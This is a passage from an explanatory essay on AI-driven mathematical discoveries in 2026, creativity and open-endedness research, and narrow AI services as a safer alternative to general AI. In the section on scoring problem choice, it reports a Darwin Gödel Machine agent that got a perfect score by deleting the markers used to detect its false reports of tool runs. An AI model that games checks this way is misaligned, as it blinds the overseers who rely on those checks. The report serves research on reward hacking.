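where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do better by a fixed power, so that even n^1.01 was out of reach for large n. In 1984 mathematicians proved an upper limit of about n^(4/3), which nobody has improved since.

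In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt and that people then improved the write-up with another OpenAI program. ScienceAlert reports that the model was general-purpose and needed little human input beyond the prompt. The model therefore chose its own approach to the problem OpenAI gave it. Almost everyone believed the conjecture, but the model spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample.

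### How the counterexample works

Erdős's construction treats points as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. On the ordinary grid, each point has four such neighbours, reached by the steps 1, −1, i and −i. Shrinking the spacing to 1/5 adds steps such as (3 + 4i)/5, because 3² + 4² = 5². This works because 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i, and dividing one by the other gives a number of absolute value 1:

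(2 + i) / (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) / 5

Every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 13 or 17, splits in the same way. Each additional prime of this kind triples the number of unit steps.

| Grid spacing | Primes used | Unit steps from each point | Points per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | 1 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| 1/65 | 5, 13 | 36 | 4,225 |
| 1/1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 108 | 1,221,025 |

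Each prime triples the number of steps but multiplies the number of points by the prime's square. Each new prime is larger than the last, so the number of points grows ever faster than the number of steps. This is why Erdős's gain is smaller than any fixed power of n.

The new construction gets many steps from one prime. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, it goes as follows:

1. *Use a larger number system.* A number field is what one gets by adding to the fractions a root of some equation, as i is a root of x² + 1 = 0. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for a + bi. In a field of degree 2f, the single prime 101 can split into f pairs of factors.
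2. *Build unit steps from the pairs.* Each pair offers an independent choice, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with f, without any new primes. Some combinations do not correspond to an actual number in the field, but using high powers of the factors more than makes up for the loss.
3. *Flatten the result.* Each number in the field has f complex coordinates, so the numbers form a grid in a space of 2f dimensions. The construction takes the grid points in a bounded region and keeps only the first coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane, like a shadow. The fields are of a special kind in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. A unit step in the plane therefore never moves a point far in the hidden coordinates.
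4. *Let the degree grow.* The number of points must not grow too quickly with f. A theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s supplies an endless tower of suitable fields, and 101 splits completely in all of them.

Suppose that each increase of f by one multiplied the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit steps by 2. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, the number of pairs would grow as n^1.1, contradicting the conjecture. The simplified proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, soon improved the result. The Decoder reports his gain as roughly 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles, or an exponent of about 1.014. Even with this improvement, the construction produces more pairs than the square grid only for sets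 of around 10^2,000,000 points.

The new step was to keep the primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow without limit. Mathematicians had already used such towers of fields to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Those problems are set in many dimensions, where a many-dimensional grid is an obvious thing to try, whereas the unit distance problem is set in the plane.

Sawin explains why people would have missed the idea. If you replace Erdős's number system with any single richer field and choose the best primes, you get essentially the same bound. A mathematician who tried this would have seen no improvement, and so no reason to try a sequence of fields. A search that keeps only steps with an immediate gain would also have stopped at a single field, but the model went on to a sequence of them.

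### How far the idea was from known mathematics

Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. He also suggests a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Suppose an expert could reconstruct it in time t after receiving a hint k bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible hint of that length, so the difficulty is roughly

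2^k + t

Guessing a 20-bit hint blindly takes about a million attempts. This applies the idea of effective support to people, who can't find a proof when the hint they are missing is too long to guess.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. Sawin proposed a later hint, which is to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the full sequence of hints is fairly short, because much of the rest was in the literature. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a closely related problem of Erdős brought unexpected tools into geometry, and Gowers thinks they needed a much longer sequence of hints for it.

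Other specialists support this estimate. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields himself. He had considered letting the degree grow, but the idea seemed frightening and such attempts often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample in about the time spent studying the model's proof, but that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a team. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, found the result a little less surprising once he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction, and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar was more impressed, and credits the model with original and ingenious ideas.

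These judgements differ mainly in emphasis. The result meets the definition of a creative leap because it is valuable and needed a method that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. It is also combinational, because it applies an existing theory to a problem where few people expected it to help. Tsimerman's experience suggests that the model's advantage was partly persistence, since the idea was not enough until somebody worked through its unpleasant details.

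The accepted view was also less likely to influence the model. Daniel Litt, who called this the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, thinks mathematicians may have been anchored to Erdős's belief. Quanta Magazine describes another AI discovery, an object that could not exist according to an influential 1996 paper. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

### From counterexamples to proofs

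Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He reasoned that a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He did not expect this reassurance to last long, and it lasted less than five months.

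In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, amid rumours that Anthropic was close to a solution, and spent millions of dollars on computing for a group of problems. OpenAI announced the result a week later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem for a year. On 20 November they published a stronger result, in which a fluid that starts out calm reaches infinite speed without any outside force. People chose the problem in both cases. The public argument over the September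 proof has been about credit, so it offers little evidence on whether the ideas were new.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. Resident reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

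One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every condition links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. In some of these puzzles nearly all the conditions can hold at once, and in others almost none can. The conjecture states that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her comment is the clearest expert testimony to a new idea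 in the October release.

Experts saw the release's other celebrated proof differently. It concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used in 1859 to study the prime numbers. For numbers s with real part above 1, it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and a standard method extends it to other complex numbers. The places where it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from a well-understood series of exceptions, all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October nobody could rule out zeros with real parts as close to 1 as you like. OpenAI's model proved the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. In terms of primes, the usual estimate of how many there are below x is then wrong by at most about x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis gives about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these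 are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had produced this proof would receive a Fields Medal at once (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see the result in his lifetime. But when he and others studied the proof, they found many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never combined, Hindustan Times reports. This suggests that a proof can merit a Fields Medal even if it is mostly combinational.

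Opinions of what the models could do in number theory had changed within months. In an interview with Epoch AI that was online by March, Litt had said that models were not very good at it.

On 24 November OpenAI also settled how quickly one can multiply large matrices, a question on which AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve had made small improvements. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the result. In October OpenAI had published a method that multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, and the November proof showed that no faster method exists. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 for the best earlier method and 8 for the schoolbook method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so this is another case in which the prevailing guess did not hold a model back.

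### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version that covers a larger family of functions. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and several groups had checked it by the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed, that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker also accepted it.

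The human contribution was much larger than in the unit distance case. Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis since childhood and had studied the tools he thought he might need. In his announcement, he writes that he had Claude combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to the right situation for using them. Claude then used some mathematics that he admits he has little mastery of, and he says his own summary of those parts may make no sense. He has not released his prompts, so outsiders cannot tell exactly who contributed what.

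One of the starting points also came from another AI system. Alpöge recognised an argument in OpenAI's October results as a weak form of a method due to the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and a different company's model then helped to develop the idea. His timeline begins on the day OpenAI released those results, and the proof was finished on 16 November.

### Size against divisibility

The proof has two main parts. The first turns the hypothesis into a statement about prime numbers. It takes a weighted sum of certain primes and subtracts the expected total. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, this corrected sum would sometimes rise far above √x. Showing that the sum stays below roughly √x over suitable long ranges is therefore enough to prove the hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, describes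 this part as well understood.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short version that needs only the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains that a zero in the wrong place would still be detectable in the sum at these points. But Holtz does not prove the bound on the sum, which is the second and much harder part.

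That part descends from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. To limit the number of solutions N, one builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over, in the way that (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repetitions. If each solution counts m times, then

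N ≤ d / m

When d = 1,000, there are at most 1,000 solutions if m = 1 and at most 100 if m = 10. The method succeeds if m can be made large without raising d too much.

For whole numbers, divisibility takes the place of roots, and size that of degree. Suppose a nonzero whole number is smaller than 10¹⁰⁰ and divisible by N different primes, all above 100. Each prime contributes a factor of more than 10², so N must be below 50. If each prime divides the number ten times, N must be below 5. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* identifies this tension between high divisibility and limited size as one of the central ideas in Rubinstein's exposition of the proof.

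Repeated divisibility is hard to arrange, however. With polynomials one can use derivatives, because a repeated root is also a root of the derivative, but whole numbers have no derivative. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in *theta lifts*, an established technique for turning a function with one set of symmetries into a function with another. They planned a chain of lifts, each serving as one more repetition. Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, which means about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one-line proposal to astonish other mathematicians, and MeteoWeb calls the chain the decisive creative leap.

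It partly resembles the idea behind the unit distance proof. In both, the model used a known construction and let a quantity that people usually keep small and fixed grow with the problem. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this kind of step would suit a system that can work through long, tedious calculations.

### New mathematics or a new connection

Understanding AI quotes the leading mathematician Terence Tao explaining in March 2026 why people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis. He said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas. In October he still thought that a proof might not come until 2050.

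Specialists' findings so far fit the second possibility better. Rubinstein's guide links the distribution of primes to elliptic curves, a class of equations with its own theory, and to theta functions. Number theorists had long studied all of these, and Riemann himself used a theta function in his 1859 paper, so the areas were not completely separate, but nobody had joined them in this way to prove the hypothesis. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann proof. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, thought it too early to say how much of the proof was deep new theory and how much came from existing techniques.

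The question remains open because people still understand the proof poorly. On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, reduced the 17 million lines to about 76,000, and the short version passed six checking programs, two of them Lean's own. Most of the original code was therefore unnecessary, and its length is no measure of the depth of the ideas. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove in ordinary mathematical language.

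In the second Hindustan Times report on the proof, Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago borrows Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari says that Alpöge found the volume with the proof and took it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. A language model's support, the set of texts it could produce, is a library of this kind. Almost everything in it is worthless, so nobody could have found this volume by taking books down at random. Between them, Claude and Alpöge must have made some very good judgements about which constructions were worth pursuing.

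The proof meets the definition of a creative leap if the chain of lifts is as new to the problem as Alpöge believes. No specialist has pointed to an earlier use. The proof would also be transformational if mathematicians drew a concept from it that changed how they work on other problems. The company Axiom Math has already announced an extension to another family of zeta functions, but this shows only that the method works on close relatives of the original problem.

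### Selected successes and undisclosed training

Companies publish their models' successes and say much less about their failures. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it reported a cost of less than $2,000 for each, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. Wood points out that models also often claim proofs that turn out to be wrong. The October release is more informative because OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted. If each family of results had answered one problem, the model would have succeeded on about 9% of them, but the families and problems do not correspond one-to-one.

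Selection can greatly skew estimates of how often a model has a good idea, but it matters much less for whether a model can have one at all, because a single clear case is enough. Selection could still mislead if the published problems happened to have easy solutions nobody had noticed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one whose solution would be a warning sign. So nobody can say that a company picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy.

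The companies also keep their training data secret. A model cannot have copied a whole proof that did not exist, but it may have read something close to the decisive step. In the unit distance case, Victor Wang thinks the model's reasoning probably drew on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna about towers of fields. The model's paper did not properly cite the related literature. Wood observes that if a human author left out such work, we would assume they had never seen it, whereas the model is in some sense familiar with all of it. Nine specialists searched for precedents, which is about as good a test of originality as a human author would face, and found many for the separate parts but none for the combination.

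None of these models posed the problem it solved. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said, some months before the Riemann proof, that the company's model Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. The closest to an exception came in August, after Anthropic had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it proved that more than two thirds of the zeros lie where Riemann said they should, up from a little over two fifths. Nobody had asked for that result, but Claude recognised that it was worth keeping and offered to write it up as a paper. However, mathematicians had been asking for about a century how many zeros obey the hypothesis.

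## Whether a system must choose its own problems

People chose nearly all the problems that AI systems solved in 2026, and had stated some of them more than a century earlier. Hassabis wants AI to pose important conjectures as well as settle them. More radically, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think that a person or program that aims directly at a great discovery will usually miss it, because the steps that lead there rarely resemble it. Engineers developed vacuum tubes to detect and amplify radio and telephone signals, and decades later the tubes made electronic computers possible. Charles Babbage, designing mechanical computers in the 1830s, had no reason to work on anything like them. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that the more ambitious a goal is, the less apparent progress towards it reveals about where to search next.

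### A maze that misleads

Solving a problem sometimes requires a move that looks like a step backwards. To escape a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, you first have to push them together. Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied this difficulty in *Abandoning Objectives*, using simulated robots in a maze.

A small neural network steers each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. An evolutionary algorithm copies the networks with the best scores, changes the copies at random and tests them. Normally the score is how close the robot is to the exit when its time runs out. In the harder of the two mazes, dead ends lead towards the exit, while the real route passes through places further from it. A robot stuck in a dead end 20 units from the exit outscores one that is 60 units away but on the right route, so the algorithm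 keeps selecting networks that steer robots into the dead end.

*Novelty search* replaces this score with a measure of how unusual the robot's behaviour is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the place where the robot stops, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest places where other robots have stopped, and dist is the square of the distance. The other robots include the current ones and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual in their time. A robot whose nearest neighbours all stopped 2 units away scores 4, and one whose nearest neighbours stopped 30 units away scores 900. The first robot to reach a dead end scores well, but once many others have stopped there, a new arrival scores almost nothing. So the robots spread through the maze until one of them reaches the exit.

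Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, and added a control in which the algorithm picked networks at random.

| Networks selected for | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the harder maze, then, rewarding closeness to the exit was no better than rewarding nothing. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot. Networks selected for the distance they walked in 15 seconds covered 2.9 metres on average, while those selected for moving in new ways covered 4.0 metres. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling over, but once those run out, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

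Novelty search depended heavily on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could end up somewhere new by wandering off across the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search using the usual score. The results also depended on how the program measured novelty. In another test, it counted a robot as novel if its distance from the exit was unusual. Two robots in quite different parts of the maze could then look identical, and the success rate fell to 11 of 40. So somebody still has to judge which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general, and suggest using it to find rough solutions that an ordinary search can then refine.

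The maze also remained a closed-ended task throughout, with a fixed exit and a program that checked whether each robot had stopped within five units of it. Only the reward along the way changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence against rewarding apparent progress, but it doesn't show that a system needs to choose its own final goal. The unit distance proof supports this reading, since OpenAI's model pursued a goal that people had set, even through a stage when its method brought no gain. Such a system does have to choose its intermediate problems, such as which special case to try or which lemma to prove first.

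A website called Picbreeder provides some evidence about how setting a goal affects a search. Visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked and letting a program vary them. *NOVELEAT* describes how Stanley and Brian Woolley made some of the finished pictures the targets of an ordinary evolutionary search, which failed to reach the same level of sophistication. The visitors had succeeded without a target because they could see that a picture was promising before anyone knew what it would lead to. A machine that works without a target needs some substitute for their taste.

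### Hard to predict but possible to learn

Novelty alone is a poor substitute, since random noise is always new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second condition. They imagine a system that produces a series of things, such as scientific papers or strategies for a game, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after studying the first t. The system is *open-ended* for this observer if it meets two conditions:

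- *Novelty*: for an observer who stops studying at any point t, there is always a later product that is harder to predict than the one before.
- *Learnability*: the more of the series the observer has studied, the smaller the error on any given future product.

The simplest formula that satisfies both is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. An observer who has seen 10 products makes an error of 1 on the 11th and 90 on the 100th. After 99 products, the error on the 100th is only 1.

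Physics since Newton is a fair example. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but learning each theory makes the next less baffling. A television showing static fails the first condition, because once you know it is static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that jumps between unrelated channels fails the second, because having watched the earlier channels doesn't help you predict the next.

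Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, treating the successive versions of the program during training as its products. Experts found its moves hard to predict and improved by studying them, yet later versions could still beat players who had done so. The rules and aim of Go never changed, so by this definition a system can be open-ended without choosing its own goal. Self-play supplied new problems because every improvement also produced a stronger opponent. Hughes and colleagues add that AlphaGo's discoveries stay within one game, and that this kind of self-play cannot combine insights from different fields. Their definition also allows a system to leave some possibilities unexplored, and they cite the simple tricks that beat superhuman Go programs as an example.

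Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended. An observer who could learn the whole distribution of the training data would eventually be able to predict everything in the model's output except random variation, as with the static. No human could learn the whole distribution, and people forget most of what they read, so the model may well seem endlessly new to them. A larger limitation, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, is that the argument applies only to a model that keeps drawing from the same distribution. New material in the prompt, together with an outside check on validity, can lead the model outside that distribution. The mathematical systems of 2026 worked in roughly this way. For example, an argument in OpenAI's October results became a starting point for Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

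### Systems that set their own tasks

A system can also keep learning by changing the tasks it practises. AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. A program picked the tasks that offered the most to learn. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA's new skills began to level off after about a month because the range of tasks and the agent's network were both too limited.

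OMNI-EPIC, which Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia presented in 2024, has no fixed list of tasks. It writes each one as computer code, along with the surroundings in which it takes place. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* describes the process:

1. The system picks a task from an archive, which starts with a few examples such as crossing a bridge or kicking a ball through posts.
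2. A language model describes a variation on the task and writes the code for it.
3. Another language model judges whether the new task is interesting, which means novel, creative, fun, useful, and neither too easy nor too hard.
4. If it is, a simulated agent practises the task by reinforcement learning.
5. The task joins the archive, together with the trained agent and a record of whether it succeeded.

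The system had invented more than 200 tasks when the researchers stopped it because of computing costs. The tasks included football with two goals, dodgeball, and clearing dishes from the tables of a crowded restaurant. The variety is impressive given so few examples, though people had already thought of all these activities. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford objected that the system isn't truly open-ended, because its language models learned from human data and no longer change. Clune hopes that a growing archive could eventually lead such a system far from human ideas, but a run of 200 tasks is too short to show whether it would.

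The laboratory also tested a language model's judgment on games with a defined way to win. Its program Intelligent Go-Explore saves positions during a game, and GPT-4 selects the ones promising enough to return to. In a text game about collecting coins, the program won 22 of 25 games, while four other methods won none. Those methods didn't save positions, though, so some of the advantage may have come from saving positions rather than from GPT-4's choices.

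The Darwin Gödel Machine, which members of the same laboratory presented with the company Sakana AI in 2025, is a programming agent that changes its own code. It consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. A language model analyses one of the agent's failures and proposes an improvement, which the agent makes to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, with problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%.

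The Darwin Gödel Machine got much worse results when it always built on its latest agent, which supports Lehman and Stanley's argument for keeping apparent failures. The system chose how to improve, but the researchers had chosen the goal and the tests that defined improvement, and the language model's weights stayed the same. The improvements were sensible engineering, such as better editing tools and comparing several attempts at a repair.

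### Machine-made conjectures

Programs have been proposing mathematical conjectures for decades. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, which searched for inequalities between properties of graphs (networks of points and links). One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no links among them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. A later version of Graffiti kept a conjecture only if it held for every graph in a database and, for at least one of them, gave a tighter bound than all the earlier conjectures. This made proposing conjectures a closed-ended task, and the results were good enough to occupy serious mathematicians. However, Fajtlowicz had chosen the properties, so the program could connect existing concepts but not introduce a new one.

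Language models can also propose research questions in ordinary words, which are much harder to grade. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language processing researchers to write project ideas and to rate ideas without knowing their source. The raters gave a language model's ideas an average of 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas. A year later, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea, and other experts rated the finished projects. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's ideas were no longer rated higher. The model is now far out of date, but the experiment shows that rating a question before anyone has worked on it can be very misleading. This is also a reason for caution about He-Yueya and colleagues' experiment, in which a predictor of citations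 rated the ideas in advance.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. In October, China launched an alliance of eight institutions whose aims include AI models for generating conjectures, according to The Indian Express. Good definitions would be stronger evidence of creative leaps, because they can supply missing concepts, whereas conjectures can be stated entirely in existing ones, as Graffiti's were.

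### Scoring the choice of problem

Some leaps begin with a question nobody has asked. When Einstein began extending relativity to accelerating observers in 1907, no one had assigned him the problem. A system that works only on assigned problems could not have started until someone else thought of it. One reply is that choosing a problem can itself be a closed-ended task. If a program can score the quality of a problem, a system can search for high-scoring problems just as it searches for proofs.

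One possible score is *learning progress*:

learning progress = success rate after practice − success rate before practice

A task on which practice raises the success rate from 30% to 50% scores 20 points. A task the system has already mastered scores zero, as does one on which it never improves. Television static also scores zero, because studying it doesn't make it more predictable. This is an elegant way to keep a system at the edge of its abilities, but it doesn't measure whether a task is important. A system could keep improving for a very long time by multiplying longer and longer numbers. Lehman and Stanley point out that a robot could forever learn to stop at slightly different points in a maze, and that no human observer would care, even though each stop is technically a new skill. Hughes and colleagues similarly worry that a mathematical system could end up pursuing obscure theorems.

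A language model that judges how interesting a task is, as in OMNI-EPIC, partly addresses this because it has learned from what people find worth writing about. But its judgements may become unreliable once a system optimises for them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) discusses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to cause this because it is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing measured.

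A simple model shows when the law does serious damage. Suppose a problem's score S is the sum of its true value V and the judge's error E:

S = V + E

If V and E are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of a problem's advantage in score reflects its true value. If a system proposes 1,000 problems and picks the one with the highest score, that problem's true value will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 3.2 for a perfect judge's pick. Even a rather poor judge is therefore very useful for choosing from a list.

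Training a system to raise the score is more dangerous, because it changes what is on the list. The system can learn where the judge goes wrong and produce problems with a large E and very little V. OMNI-EPIC was fairly safe from this, because its language models did not learn from the judge's verdicts. The Darwin Gödel Machine was less safe. In one experiment, its researchers scored agents on whether they stopped reporting tool runs that had never happened. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false reports.

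Better judges would help, but it is unclear what to train them on. In *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, Patel notes that it can take decades or longer to find out which ideas were right. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre with the planets on circular orbits, his predictions were less accurate than those of the old system, so a judge of accuracy would have rejected his theory. Patel thinks that such theories survive through forms of judgement that nobody understands well enough to turn into a training reward. Tao adds the example of Johannes Kepler, who noticed that the six known planets had five gaps between their orbits, and that there are exactly five regular solids. Kepler proposed that the solids fit into the gaps, and found the theory beautiful. A judge of beauty would have accepted it, although it was wrong. It was still an excellent problem for Kepler to work on,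 because his wish to test it led him to Tycho Brahe's precise measurements, from which he worked out that the planets move in ellipses.

The method behind the proofs of 2026, strong optimisation against a dependable verifier, doesn't carry over easily to choosing what to prove, because there is no reliable score for how good a problem is. This doesn't show that a machine cannot choose good problems, since people have no reliable score either, and they also chase fashions and citations.

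### What solving alone would leave out

On 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI's mass release of manuscripts, Terence Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech on what mathematics is for. Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0* that solving open problems was always a stand-in for more valuable long-term goals. It was a good one while proofs were scarce, because anyone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop new techniques and a better understanding. AI companies concentrated on proofs because a computer can check them, they need no experiments, and there is a huge digital literature to learn from. Now that proofs are becoming abundant, Tao considers further "blind optimization" of problem-solving harmful to the field.

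The Indian Express reports that Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people as they explore but are not destinations. Failed attempts and partial results can be worth more than the solution, and a machine that reaches the solution quickly may stop people from exploring other approaches. Lehman and Stanley's argument about mazes similarly holds that useful discoveries lie along routes that a direct search would skip. In remarks from September quoted by Willison, Tao also warns that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas.

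Tao's August essay describes what should happen after someone finds a proof. Others check it, somebody explains it clearly, and the community digests and accepts it. Finally it enters textbooks, where mathematicians restate it in its natural generality and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao regards this last stage as the most valuable and the hardest to optimise, and he points out that today's AI systems learned their mathematics from what it produced. If machines automated only the search for proofs, the training data for later models might contain fewer new concepts, even with far more theorems.

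Events since the lecture partly count against this worry, though it is plausible. A quick solution can also be a step towards something else, as OpenAI's October results were for Alpöge. AI can help with the later stages too, as Claude did in shortening the Riemann proof. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests that a new and compelling explanation of why an idea is natural should earn academic credit, much as a new proof has. Such explanations would be valuable training material, though much harder to score than proofs.

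OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) reports that Tao already expected in March that choosing the right problem would become the scarce skill. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, is confident that there will be problems left to choose. He imagines that AI has solved every problem in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures that connects number theory with other fields. He thinks it would be as naive to say that this had finished number theory as to say that the periodic table finished chemistry. The comparison also suggests where a machine might find its next problem, since chemists used the gaps in Mendeleev's table to work out which elements to look for.

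## Whether narrow systems could stand in for general intelligence

If people keep choosing the problems, they may not need an AI system that can do everything. A collection of narrow systems, each good at one kind of closed-ended task, might supply the drugs, materials and theories that people hope to get from general AI. The main reason to prefer narrow systems is safety. Many researchers fear that people could lose control of a system that exceeds human ability in nearly every field and pursues its own goals, and nobody knows how to rule this out. If narrow systems could supply the breakthroughs, people would have much less reason to risk building such a system.

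### Services in place of a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives the most detailed plan for such a collection, which he calls *comprehensive AI services*. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a floor that represents all possible tasks. A request goes to the service that covers it. If none does, another service develops one, because developing services is itself a service. Slower and more expensive services back up that service by doing research on AI itself. Together the services could cover everything a person can do, so Drexler counts the collection as general intelligence, although no single agent runs it.

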